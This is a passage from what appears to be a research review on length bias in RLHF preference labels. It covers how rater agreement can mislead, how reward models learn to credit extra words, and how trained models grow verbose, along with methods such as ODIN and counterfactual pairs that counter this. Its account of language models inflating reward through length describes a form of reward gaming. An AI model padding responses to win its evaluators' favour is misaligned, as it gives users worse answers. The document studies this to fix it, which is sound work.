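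The treatment of ties matters even more than the choice of systems. The 55.0% figure treats a case as a disagreement when one expert declares a tie and the other picks a winner. When Hwang and colleagues relaxed this rule, agreement rose to 82.9%. They describe the change as giving half credit, but half credit couldn't raise the figure above 77.5%, so they probably counted these cases as full agreement. A study of long reports with a strict rule and a study of short answers with a lenient one could therefore report very different agreement even if length had no effect.

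Raters of very short texts also agree less when the two texts are closely matched. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) report that the researchers who made the dataset of Reddit summaries agreed about 65% of the time on two summaries from the same trained model, but about 80% of the time when one came from a weaker model and the other from a person. That 15-point difference is nearly as large as the one for long reports.

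People are also less consistent with themselves when two responses are close. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the ten participants who judged the same pairs again after three days preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. They did so for 73.9% of the pairs where they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% of those where they had called it slightly better. These figures are rough because they come from only 75 repeated judgements. But if people change their own judgements this often, some of the disagreement between raters must come from this inconsistency rather than from differences in taste or reading.

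### Breaking a long text into smaller judgements

Raters might disagree more about long texts because a single overall verdict has to combine too many smaller ones. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) studied how people judge the faithfulness of long summaries, meaning whether the source supports what the summary claims. It first surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more. Only 44 had people judge the long summaries, and only 12 of those reported how well the judges agreed.

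Krishna and colleagues then compared two methods of rating faithfulness on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. The summaries averaged a little over 200 words. In one method, three annotators each gave the whole summary a single score. In the other, three annotators marked each clause as faithful or not, and the summary's score was the percentage of clauses marked faithful.

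| Summaries | Spread with one overall score | Spread with clause-by-clause judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

*Standard deviation between annotators on a 100-point scale, from Krishna and colleagues*

Judging smaller units of text brought annotators' scores closer together, but part of the improvement may come from averaging. Suppose a summary has 20 clauses. One annotator marks the third and fifth as false, and another marks the eleventh and eighteenth. Both scores come to 90 out of 100, although the annotators disagree about every error.

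Krishna and colleagues also calculated what would happen if each annotator judged a different random subset of the clauses. With half the clauses, the summaries stayed in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.89 with the full results), but the annotators' scores differed more as the share of clauses fell. This supports the idea that raters who read different parts of a long response will disagree more. However, real raters don't skip text at random, and if they all skip the ends of responses, as many did in PreferRead, the skipping won't cause this kind of disagreement.

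The study included no short summaries for comparison, so it can't show whether agreement was lower because the texts were long. Its annotators checked facts against a source, whereas a preference label also depends on the rater's priorities.

### Studies that relate agreement to length

A few studies relate agreement to length, but none adequately tests the relationship for preference labels. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) comes closest to a positive result. Nakamura, Tan and Yean, the three doctoral students in political science who wrote it, classified 100 texts from each of 14 earlier studies without discussing them. When they compared texts within the same study, length was the only significant predictor of disagreement. But they were deciding whether a single text belonged in a category, not choosing between two responses that could differ in length. They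 also found that clarifying a vague set of instructions increased agreement, so some of the disagreement wasn't inherent in the texts.

*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) found, by contrast, that text length was not a factor in the larger differences between annotators' ratings. Three annotators rated how subjective each of 1,000 texts was, and longer texts tended to get higher subjectivity scores.

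*DEEPREPOQA* (Peng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses more relevant text: 360 answers to questions about software. Three human experts and three language models scored each answer. The correlation between the two groups' average scores was about 0.98 for answers of up to 300 words and 0.92 for longer ones. This correlation measures agreement between people and models, and it also depends on how much quality varies within each length group. The human experts agreed well overall, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84, but the paper doesn't report alpha separately for short and long answers.

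Two studies of paired responses address this question indirectly. In PreferRead, de Langis and colleagues found that raters who disagreed hadn't read a smaller share of the words than those who agreed, but the dataset leaves out the longest responses. Yang and colleagues found no clear relation between the length gap between two documents and how often lawyers chose the higher-level one, but this is different from how often two lawyers agreed with each other.

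*AsymmetryZero* (2026) has a more suitable design, but its judges are language models. It relates the severity of disagreement on each criterion to the logarithm of response length, adjusting for which run of the tested systems produced the response. The judges seemed to disagree somewhat more on longer responses, but there was no clear evidence that length affected panels of smaller models more than panels of stronger ones.

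Researchers could apply a similar design to existing human labels. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), MultiPref has 10,461 response pairs for 5,323 prompts, each pair labeled by two experts and two crowdworkers. With about two pairs per prompt, researchers could compare agreement on a longer and a shorter pair for the same prompt. They would still need an independent estimate of the quality gap within each pair, because the longer pair might also be closer in quality.

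### How raters can agree on the worse response

Suppose such a study found that agreement stayed high for long responses. This wouldn't establish that raters were judging them well. Take pairs in which the longer response is worse. A rater who reads carefully chooses the better response 80% of the time, and one who doesn't read picks the longer response. If a randomly chosen rater is right with probability a, two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

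agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If everyone reads, a is 0.8 and agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 68%. If only 30% read, a is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.

| Raters who read | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 68% |
| 62.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 24% | 64% |
| 10% | 8% | 85% |

Accuracy falls with each row, while agreement falls and then rises. If fewer raters read carefully as responses get longer, agreement plotted against length could have the same U shape. A researcher who measured only the first and third rows would see agreement fall by four points and might not suspect that accuracy had fallen by 56.

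The agreement is misleading because raters share a shortcut. If the 90% in the last row who don't read chose at random instead, accuracy would be 53% and agreement only 50%, and the developer could tell from the low agreement that something was wrong.

A correction for chance may or may not expose the shortcut, depending on how the researcher records the choices. Cohen's kappa for two raters is

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

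where expected agreement is what the raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. In *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 pairs as suitable and another accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was 0 because that much agreement is expected by chance when one person accepts everything.

Preference labels usually record which side of the screen the chosen response was on. If the website assigns sides at random, raters choose each side about half the time and expected agreement is 50%, even if they always pick the longer response. Expected agreement is different if each choice is recorded as "longer" or "shorter" instead. The following table uses the same raters as before, but the longer response is now better in half of the pairs.

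| Raters who read | Accuracy | Agreement | Kappa for left or right | Kappa for longer or shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 68% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 59% | 76% | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 53% | 91% | 0.81 | 0.02 |

In the last row, the usual kappa of 0.81 would normally count as excellent, although the raters are barely more accurate than a coin flip. The kappa for longer or shorter is close to zero because the raters agree almost entirely by choosing the longer response. However, a low value doesn't prove that raters used length as a shortcut. If everyone read carefully and the longer response was better in 90% of pairs, this kappa would fall from 0.36 to 0.17 without any length bias.

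### Filtering labels by agreement

Developers sometimes discard pairs on which raters disagree, hoping to keep the most reliable labels. The original release of HelpSteer2, for example, excluded pairs with high disagreement. Taking a majority vote is also meant to produce reliable labels, but it assumes that combining conflicting labels recovers a true signal. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* questions this assumption.

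Keeping only the pairs on which raters agree can make labels more accurate if raters agree because they read carefully, but less accurate if they agree because they prefer longer responses. For example, a developer might keep only the pairs on which three raters are unanimous. Among pairs in which the longer response is worse, if all raters read the responses, 98.5% of the remaining labels are right, compared with 80% of single labels. If 30% read them and the rest choose the longer response, only 3% of the remaining labels are right, compared with 24% of single labels.

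Keeping only unanimous pairs can also make the whole dataset favour length more strongly. Suppose 30% of raters read the responses, the rest choose the longer one, and the longer response is better in half of the pairs. Raters then choose the longer response 85% of the time overall, but 99% of the time among unanimous pairs. The share rises because the filter mostly removes pairs where the longer response was worse and at least one rater noticed.

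Filtering would also remove many pairs like the one about the necklaces, where people want different amounts of detail. A developer who keeps only the pairs raters agree on loses the evidence that some users prefer the short answer.

Gooding and Mansoor tested how rater agreement affects reward model training. They built four sets of 2,000 comparisons from the Reddit summaries: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a balanced range and one chosen at random. They then trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set. The model trained on the balanced range was best at predicting human choices in a separate test set, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was worst. They argue that pairs with very high agreement tend to have obvious differences in quality, so the reward model learns less from them.

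When the reward model was trained on the agreed pairs, its scores for news summaries had a rank correlation of 0.75 with experts' ratings of factual consistency, compared with 0.35 for the model trained on the balanced range. But the balanced-range model did better on relevance, meaning whether a summary selects the important content, with a correlation of 0.74 compared with 0.51. Filtering by agreement therefore changed which qualities the reward model learned to reward, as well as how accurately it predicted people's choices.

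## How do length-correlated labels make models verbose?

A language model can learn to write much longer responses from labels that favour length only slightly. A reward model fitted to those labels tends to score longer responses higher, sometimes even when the raters did not favour length, and the language model can then raise its score by writing more. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied summaries of Reddit posts in which the preferred summary was only slightly longer than the rejected one, yet training doubled the length of the model's summaries. Some recent reward models penalise length instead, which can make responses shorter.

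### How a reward model comes to score length

Consider a reward model whose score for a response has two parts:

reward = quality + w × length

Quality stands for everything about the content that the reward model can recognise, length is the number of words, and w is the reward added for each word. A real reward model is a neural network with no separate term for length, but its scores may still rise with length as if it had one. Rewards are in logits, the same units as the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. If two responses have equal quality, their rewards differ by w × the difference in length.

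During training, each label changes w by an amount proportional to

(length of chosen response − length of rejected response) × (1 − P(chosen response preferred))

The second factor makes a label count for more when the reward model gave it a low probability. An untrained reward model gives every choice a probability of about 50%, so all labels count about equally, and the first updates increase w overall whenever chosen responses are longer on average, whatever the raters' reasons.

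Whether the length weight w stays positive depends on what the quality term learns. If raters ignored length, followed the Bradley-Terry formula and valued only qualities the reward model can detect, w would return to zero. But w can stay positive if the model fails to detect something useful that tends to come with extra words, because rewarding length partly makes up for that failure.

For example, suppose raters who ignore length compare 100 pairs of responses, and one response in each pair is 100 words longer. In 13 pairs, the longer response makes a useful point worth 0.8 logits, which the reward model can't detect. In the other 87, the responses are equally good. The longer response should win 69% of the 13 pairs and half of the 87, or 52.5% overall. Because the reward model detects no difference in quality in any pair, it fits the labels best with w = 0.001, which adds 0.1 logits for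 100 extra words. It will add the same 0.1 logits for 100 words of padding. Raters with a slight bias toward length would have produced the same w even if the responses didn't differ in content.

### Beyond the lengths that raters judged

An advantage of 52.5% is barely noticeable, but it grows if the same slope continues.

| Extra words | Extra reward | Predicted win rate of the longer response |
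|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 300 | 0.3 | 57.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 73.1% |
| 2,000 | 2.0 | 88.1% |

*Calculated with w = 0.001 and equal quality scores*

In the example, every pair had a gap of 100 words, so only the first row is based on labels. The other rows are extrapolations, and probably poor ones, since people's preference for longer answers weakened at large gaps in the Indian-language study. A neural network can learn that the preference weakens, but only if it has labels for responses long enough to show this.

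Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether combining several reward models would catch this kind of error. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random starting points and the order or sample of their data. They were about equally accurate on new labels of the usual kind, but they often gave different scores to responses from a language model trained to score well. Averaging five of them therefore generally helped, but summaries still grew longer because all five gave higher scores to longer ones. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong way when responses are very different from those in the labeled data.

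### How far training moves the length

Developers usually train the language model to maximise its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

objective = average reward − b × divergence

The divergence, known as Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence, measures how much the trained model's probabilities for different responses depart from the starting model's. The number b sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the score b in the earlier formulas. In the best solution to this objective, the probability of each response is proportional to

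(probability under the starting model) × e^(reward / b)

With w = 0.001 and b = 0.05, an extra 100 words multiplies a response's probability by e², or about 7.4, relative to an equally good response without them. Growth stops eventually because very long responses were rare to begin with. If the starting model's lengths follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the exponent in the new distribution is

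−(length − m)² / (2s²) + w × length / b

Completing the square gives another normal distribution, equally wide but with a different mean:

new mean = m + w × s² / b

If s is 150 words, the mean rises by 0.001 × 22,500 / 0.05 = 450 words, so a model that averaged 400 words would average 850. The average reward rises by only 0.45, which corresponds to a 61% chance of being preferred to an equally good response of the old average length. Two responses from the starting model to the same prompt would differ by 450 words or more only about 3% of the time, so few labeled pairs of this kind would have a gap that large.

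The calculation assumes that reward rises linearly with length, that training reaches the best solution, and that nothing caps the length. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, capped summaries at 48 tokens. The relevant s is the spread among responses to the same prompt, because the penalty compares the two models prompt by prompt. Responses to a timetable question and a request for recipes may differ by hundreds of words, but that difference doesn't count toward s. Many developers rescale rewards before training, which changes w relative to b.

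The formula also assumes that quality scores are unrelated to length among the starting model's responses. If both follow a normal distribution together and c is their covariance, the shift becomes

(w × s² + c) / b

If quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.2 with length, c is 15. That adds 300 words, for a total of 750. This increase comes from favouring better responses, which tend to be longer, and it would occur even if w were zero. Longer responses after training therefore don't prove that the reward model rewards length itself.

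### The first detailed measurements

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced the effect of length from the labels to the trained model. They used 7-billion-parameter Llama models and three datasets, of which only WebGPT has labels from human raters. The Stack labels come from upvotes on answers to technical questions. The RLCD labels are synthetic, because a language model wrote both responses, one with instructions to be helpful and the other with instructions to be unhelpful.

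| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that favour the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Labels the reward model predicts correctly | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left at similar lengths | 2% | 53% | 27% |

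*Results from Singhal and colleagues*

The WebGPT labels favoured length the least, but training with them still more than doubled response length, and almost none of the gain in reward remained among responses of similar length. The reward model was only about six percentage points more accurate than always choosing the longer response, so it had apparently learned little besides length that the language model could improve.

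To calculate the last row, Singhal and colleagues grouped responses into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few bands contained responses from both models. With a stronger penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%. The rest of the gain isn't necessarily a reward for padding, because comparing responses within bands, like regressing on length, can also remove the effect of thoroughness.

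Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The length-only reward is highest when the response has exactly the target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. Language models simulating human judges compared the trained models with the starting models on 500 prompts per dataset. On WebGPT, the model trained with the length-only reward beat the starting model 56% of the time, and the one trained with the learned reward model beat it 58% of the time. The figures were 59% and 58%, respectively, on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD.

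This result reflects badly on the learned reward models, but it doesn't show that length alone won the comparisons. The length-only model averaged 118 tokens on WebGPT. When Singhal and colleagues instead sampled eight responses from the starting model and kept the longest, the average was 141 tokens and the win rate only 48%. Removing the length-only model's penalty for diverging from the starting model also produced longer responses, at 167 tokens, but they won less often, at 53%. The researchers suggest that the penalty discourages repetition, so the model reaches the target length by writing more descriptively. A reward for length can evidently improve content somewhat. The simulated judges may also have favoured longer responses.

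Another of their experiments roughly tests the formula for the shift in mean length. They tripled the penalty strength from 0.04 to 0.12, which should have cut the growth in length to a third.

| | Growth at 0.04 | Predicted growth at 0.12 | Actual growth at 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 130 tokens | 43 tokens | 20 tokens |
| Stack | 54 tokens | 18 tokens | 47 tokens |
| RLCD | 35 tokens | 12 tokens | 38 tokens |

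*Calculated from the average lengths in Singhal and colleagues*

The prediction is poor in all three cases, and on RLCD the responses grew slightly more under the stronger penalty. Stack responses started close to the length limit, which probably restricted their growth in both runs. Training may also have stopped before reaching the best solution. The formula shows how a tiny credit per word can have a large effect, but it can't predict how long a particular model's responses will become.

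### Why more labels don't solve the problem

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analysed how a model learns to rely on features that raters don't care about. They studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. They assume that raters respond only to real quality, so any weight the model gives to length comes from correlations in the data, not from raters' bias toward length.

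They identify two sources. Chosen responses may be longer on average, or the length gap may be correlated with the quality gap, so that credit meant for quality leaks into length. With one measure of quality and one of length, their result reduces to a weight on length proportional to

mean(g) × mean(q²) − mean(q) × mean(q × g)

where q is the quality gap and g is the length gap, both measured as chosen response minus rejected response. The derivation assumes that the predicted preferences stay fairly close to 50%.

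In an extreme case, a reward model can learn to reward only length even though raters judge only quality. Suppose one response in each pair is 100 words longer and also better, by 1 unit of quality in half the pairs and 3 units in the rest. Raters choose the better response 70% of the time, whether it is slightly or much better. A model that adds 0.85 to the reward for every 100 words and nothing for quality predicts a 70% win rate in every pair, which matches the raters' choices. Any weight on quality would make the predictions worse, because the model would then predict different win rates for the two halves.

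If the raters' accuracy had followed the Bradley-Terry formula instead, at 57% for the smaller quality gap and 71% for the larger one, a weight of 0.3 per unit of quality would have fitted perfectly and length would have received no weight. Moya and colleagues prove that the weight on length is "generically" nonzero, which allows for exceptions like this one. Developers can't count on this exception, because it requires raters to follow the formula exactly and the model to measure quality fully.

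Adding more labels of the same kind only makes the estimate of the wrong weight more precise. The post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* describes neural networks trained on data in which irrelevant features were correlated with quality. On a test that reversed the correlation, accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. The researchers also trained a small language model to recommend hotels, using data in which details such as the street number were almost perfectly correlated with the hotel's value. It chose correctly 92% of the time when the correlation held, 74% when they removed it and 64% when they reversed it. Neither experiment involved response length, and real differences in length are much less strongly correlated with quality than those street numbers were with value.

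If developers balance their labels so that chosen and rejected responses have the same average length, mean(g) is zero and only the formula's second term remains. That term is negative when longer responses tend to be better. Fitting the labels then penalizes length, because longer responses win only half the time when they should win more often. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) likewise notes that cancelling the average difference doesn't remove the leakage through correlation.

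Singhal and colleagues' results partly fit this account. They discarded pairs until the preferred response was longer as often as it was shorter, then trained new reward models. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13 on WebGPT and from 0.55 to −0.09 on Stack, but only from 0.67 to 0.62 on RLCD. The imbalance in the labels seems to have caused most of the length preference in the first two reward models, but something else kept it high in the third. Accuracy on WebGPT also dropped to 52.6%, close to guessing.

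### Reward models that penalise length

Developers of newer reward models have tried to remove the preference for length by curating their data, and some may have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where a longer solution isn't necessarily more correct. A small Llama model wrote an incorrect solution to each problem (184 words on average) and a correct one (171 words), then rewrote the correct one more verbosely (477 words).

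A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is verbose or of ordinary length. An older reward model, based on the DeBERTa network, did no better than chance when the solutions were of ordinary length but usually chose the correct one when it was verbose, because it gave higher scores to longer text. Several of the newer reward models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong solution above a verbose correct one.

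Penalizing padding can lead to the wrong answer here, though it would be reasonable if both solutions were correct. A language model trained on those scores might also leave out steps to stay brief. The researchers attribute the reversal to the curated data, which fits what the formula predicts for balanced labels, but they didn't test this by retraining the reward models on uncurated data. The test also covers only mathematics, and the verbose rewrites may have been harder to follow.

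### What came from the labels and what came later

Researchers can measure how much people share a reward model's preference for length by giving both the same pairs of answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this with 100 short questions from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o lengthened an answer to each question while changing nothing else, then shortened the longer version, so that both texts in a pair had been rewritten. Three people recruited through Prolific judged each pair, and the majority decided which answer counted as preferred.

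Participants preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while four reward models scored it higher in 60.1% on average. All four were trained on the same collection of preference data, which predates the newer reward models in *One Bias After Another*.

Participants often disagreed with one another, though. The agreement rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues report implies that only 14 of the 89 pairs with a clear majority were unanimous. The rewriting may also have changed more than length. In their sample pair, a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a long one with new details about aerobic activity and cortisol, and with phrases such as "muscular fortification". Someone could dislike that style without minding the length. The participants also weren't the people whose labels trained the reward models, so part of the difference may be between those two groups.

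The evidence from the training data is incomplete. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that length had about the same correlation with the labels as with people's choices in the experiment. If that is right, a simple preference for longer responses in the labels is unlikely to explain the reward models' scores. Leakage from some other quality might explain them, as might tendencies the networks had before they were trained on any labels.

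Singhal and colleagues examined which labels led their reward models to favour length. Most response pairs had little effect, because the reward model scored the two responses similarly throughout training. In the pairs with the largest score differences, it nearly always scored the longer response higher, even when the label favoured the shorter one. A fairly small set of easy pairs may therefore have shaped the scores for all the others.

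In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) built reward models from three language models using HH-RLHF, a dataset in which chosen responses are only about three words longer on average than rejected ones. They then trained each language model with the reward model built from it.

| Starting model | Correlation between reward and length | Growth in average length |
|---|---|---|
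| BLOOMZ | 0.39 | 2% |
| LLaMA | 0.28 | 7% |
| Alpaca | 0.18 | 34% |

*Calculated from the results in Shen and colleagues*

The reward model whose scores correlated least with length produced the most growth in response length. A reward model can give a lot of credit for each extra word and still have a low correlation with length if many other features also affect its scores. The growth also depends on how much the starting model's responses to one prompt vary in length. With only three models, the reversed order may be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to judge a reward model by its correlation with length alone.

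The penalty alone has a large effect on length. Shen and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, once with a penalty of 0.05 and once with none. The average length was 51 with the penalty and 220 without it, because removing the penalty let training optimise the reward further. GPT-4 preferred the shorter summaries 58% of the time.

Training can make a feature much more common even when the labels show no apparent preference for it. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments with the HH-RLHF helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were in list form. After training, roughly 50% of the model's responses were lists when it was trained with any of three of the five reward models, or with all five combined. A developer who compared the preferred and rejected responses before training would have found no sign of the problem.

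Training sometimes makes responses shorter. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained a model to write news summaries, rewarding it for factual consistency. Its summaries quickly became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a brief, general summary has fewer claims that could be wrong.

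## What can be done when labels are collected or used?

Developers can change how raters produce labels or correct for length afterward. A correction can stop a reward model from giving credit for length, but it can't add information about an error that every rater missed. Better collection methods can help raters catch such errors, although much of the evidence for these methods comes from other kinds of rating.

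### Changing how raters work

If both responses in a pair are about equally long, raters can't use length as a shortcut when they skim or as a sign of effort. They may still skim and miss errors, but their mistakes no longer favour the longer response. People have judged length-matched pairs in studies such as *SyRuP*, so the method is practical. But a dataset of only matched pairs contains no evidence about how much detail people want.

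HelpSteer2's raters gave each response a separate rating for verbosity. This mainly addresses vague instructions, because raters no longer have to guess whether their overall verdict should include a deduction for wordiness. The developer can decide later how much wordiness should count. But a separate rating doesn't show that the overall verdicts depend any less on length. Trainee teachers' ratings of separate qualities influenced one another, and they judged level of detail less accurately than spelling or grammar. A scale from brief to wordy also can't distinguish a useful caveat from filler. It might be better to ask raters whether the response leaves out anything the reader needs, and then whether it includes anything unnecessary.

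Developers can also instruct raters on how to treat detail, for example by asking them to give credit for a detail only if the person asking could use it, and to choose the shorter response if both make the same useful points. Nakamura and colleagues found that clarifying vague instructions increased agreement between annotators, but those annotators were sorting texts into categories. In essay grading, trainee teachers who were told to grade only the content still took off marks for spelling mistakes. Even if raters follow the instructions, their labels will reflect the developer's view of how much detail is right, and may hide real differences in how much detail users want.

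Paying raters for reading time is meant to discourage skimming. PreferRead paid $3 for ten pairs, or 30 cents a pair. At that rate, someone who reads 200 words a minute would earn $12 an hour on pairs with 300 words in total, but only $2.25 an hour on pairs with 1,600. A flat rate therefore gives raters the strongest reason to skim the longest pairs. Paying a tenth of a cent per word would bring the long pairs up to $12 an hour, but someone who skimmed them would earn even more per hour. Paying for reading time is only a proposal for preference labels, and money may not be enough, since the lawyers who compared legal documents typically used about a tenth of the time they were allowed.

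Another proposal is to ask raters a question about the later part of a response to check whether they reached it. The passage's position should vary, because raters who expect a question about the last paragraph may read only that. Suppose each question has four possible answers and concerns a random part of the response. A rater who reads only the first half would answer about 62.5% correctly, including lucky guesses, while one who reads everything might get 95% right. Over 40 pairs, with one question per pair, that is 25 correct answers compared with 38. A correct answer still doesn't show that the rater noticed an error in the passage.

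Asking annotators to judge smaller units of a response makes it harder for them to skip text or rely on a general impression. This brought annotators' scores closer together in *LongEval*, which tested the faithfulness of long summaries rather than preferences. A developer who uses this method for preferences must also decide how to combine the judgements. Suppose one response makes 10 useful points in 12 clauses, and another makes 14 in 28. The shorter response has a higher percentage of useful clauses (83% against 50%), but the longer one makes more useful points.

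Letting raters call a tie helps when the responses are so close that they would otherwise use length or apparent effort to decide. Suppose 30 out of 100 pairs are equally good, and raters who have to choose pick the longer response in 24 of them. If they also pick it in half of the other 70, the longer response wins 59% of all pairs. If they could call the 30 equal pairs ties, it would win 50% of the rest. Watts and colleagues allowed ties in their study of Indian languages, and raters still slightly favored longer answers. The study can't show how much stronger that tendency would have been without ties.

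| Change | Main cause it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Match lengths | Skimming and apparent effort | Used to compare models |
| Rate verbosity separately | Vague instructions | Used in HelpSteer2, with an uncertain effect on length bias |
| Explain how to treat detail | Vague instructions | Related tests in text classification and essay grading |
| Pay for reading time | Skimming | Proposal |
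| Ask about later parts | Skimming | Proposal |
| Judge smaller units | Skimming | Tested on the faithfulness of summaries |
| Allow ties | Apparent effort, when responses are close | Used on preference labels, but effect on length bias uncertain |

### A reward model with two outputs

ODIN, a method from 2024, gives a reward model separate outputs for quality and length. The developer discards the length output before training the language model, which then earns rewards only for quality (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*). ODIN's training objective discourages any correlation between the quality output and length, so that the reward model learns to put the effect of length in the output that will be discarded.

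In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) rebuilt ODIN on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small language model. They tested it on Chatbot Arena votes in which people had preferred a clearly shorter response. ODIN matched 46.3% of these votes, compared with 24.9% for an ordinary reward model.

However, the language model trained with ODIN did worse, winning 11% of its comparisons with Llama 2 7B on AlpacaEval, compared with 28% for a model trained with the ordinary reward model. The ODIN-trained model's responses were half as long as the other model's, and the automated judge may have favoured longer ones. The original ODIN used a different base model, so the rebuilt version's results may not reflect how well the original works.

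Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, object that removing the correlation between quality scores and length doesn't necessarily make the scores independent of length. Suppose equal numbers of responses have 100, 300 and 500 words, and the quality output gives the 300-word responses one score and all the others the same lower score. The correlation is zero, but the score still depends on length. They also point out that length can be part of quality, most obviously when the user asks for a particular length.

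### Changing length and content separately

Kim, Oh and Lee's own method uses counterfactual pairs, which show what would have happened if only the length or only the content of a response had been different. They began with 50,000 pairs from a large preference dataset, in which the chosen response was always the longer one. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote some responses to change the length but keep the content, by adding or removing material such as filler and repetition. It rewrote others to change the content but keep the length, for example by removing a detail or replacing a fact. A classifier checked whether the rewrites meant to keep the content had preserved the meaning.

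Kim and colleagues then looked for pairs in which length had determined a reward model's choice. If a model prefers a 400-word response A to a 200-word response B, but prefers B once A has been cut to 200 words, its preference has flipped. They classified a pair as length-biased if more than half of such comparisons produced a flip, and 47% of pairs met this criterion.

They then trained reward models on comparisons that label B as better than the shortened A, and on comparisons that label the original A as better than a version of the same length with worse content. Together, these should teach the reward model to respond to content when length doesn't indicate which response is better.

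| Reward model used in training | Agreement with votes for clearly shorter responses | AlpacaEval win rate of the trained model | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.9% | 28.5% | 2,048 |
| ODIN, rebuilt | 46.3% | 11.3% | 1,026 |
| Ordinary, retrained on counterfactual pairs | 49.3% | 32.6% | 1,118 |

*Results from Kim and colleagues. The win rates have no correction for length.*

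The trained model's responses became much shorter and won slightly more often. This is better evidence than the reward model's agreement with votes, which was measured only on pairs in which people chose the shorter response. On those pairs, a reward model that always chose the shorter response would score 100%, and one that guessed would score 50%.

Both reward models scored close to guessing on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which the better response is known. The ordinary model averaged 48.6% accuracy and the retrained one 50.6%. It is unclear how a reward model that weak could improve a language model, so the AlpacaEval result needs repeating with stronger reward models.

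The relabelling may also remove legitimate preferences for thoroughness. Suppose response A makes five useful points in 400 words, and GPT-4o-mini drops two of them when it cuts the response to 200. If the classifier doesn't detect the loss and the reward model now scores response B higher, the method will treat the original preference as length bias, even though A was better. The method uses a reward model rather than human judgment to identify which pairs have length bias.

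### Changing the prompt instead of the response

Cai and colleagues compare the same response under two prompts, one of which has an added length limit. If the chosen response has 180 words, for example, they might add a limit of 100 words. The response is over that limit, so the reward model should score it higher with the original prompt. If the rejected response has 120 words, they might add a limit of 150. That response is within the limit, so the reward model should score it higher with the new prompt.

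Using r(prompt, response) for the reward, the method minimises

loss = −ln P₁ − k × ln P₂

P₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(r(limit broken, chosen) − r(original, chosen)))

P₂ = 1 / (1 + e^(r(original, rejected) − r(limit obeyed, rejected)))

where k sets the weight of the second part. Both sides of each comparison contain the same response, so the reward model can't reduce the loss by giving every long response a higher score. It has to consider whether the length suits the prompt. The raters' original choice still has an effect, because the original prompt should win with the chosen response and lose with the rejected one.

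Cai and colleagues first showed that ordinary reward models relied little on the prompt. The six models they trained on OpenAssistant, a dataset of human preferences, were 56% to 64% accurate. When they replaced every prompt with the words "empty prompt", accuracy was 58% to 65%, and the models made the same choice as before in about 88% to 92% of pairs. The chosen response was longer in 59.8% of the test pairs, so always choosing the longer response would have done about as well as the reward models.

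To test quality separately from length, Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, once with the chosen response longer and once with the rejected response longer. Most of the ordinary reward models scored no more than 60% on this test. They scored close to 50% on another test, of whether a response obeyed a length instruction. Cai and colleagues report that their method improved performance on both tests. Adding length instructions to ordinary preference pairs improved performance on the length test but reduced accuracy on the quality test, so changing the comparison seems to matter.

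The quality test is valid only if the raters' original choice still holds after GPT-4o has changed the length of both responses. If a response won because of a detail that its shorter version omits, the test will count a reward model as wrong for preferring the other response, even though the detail is gone.

### Training on ties

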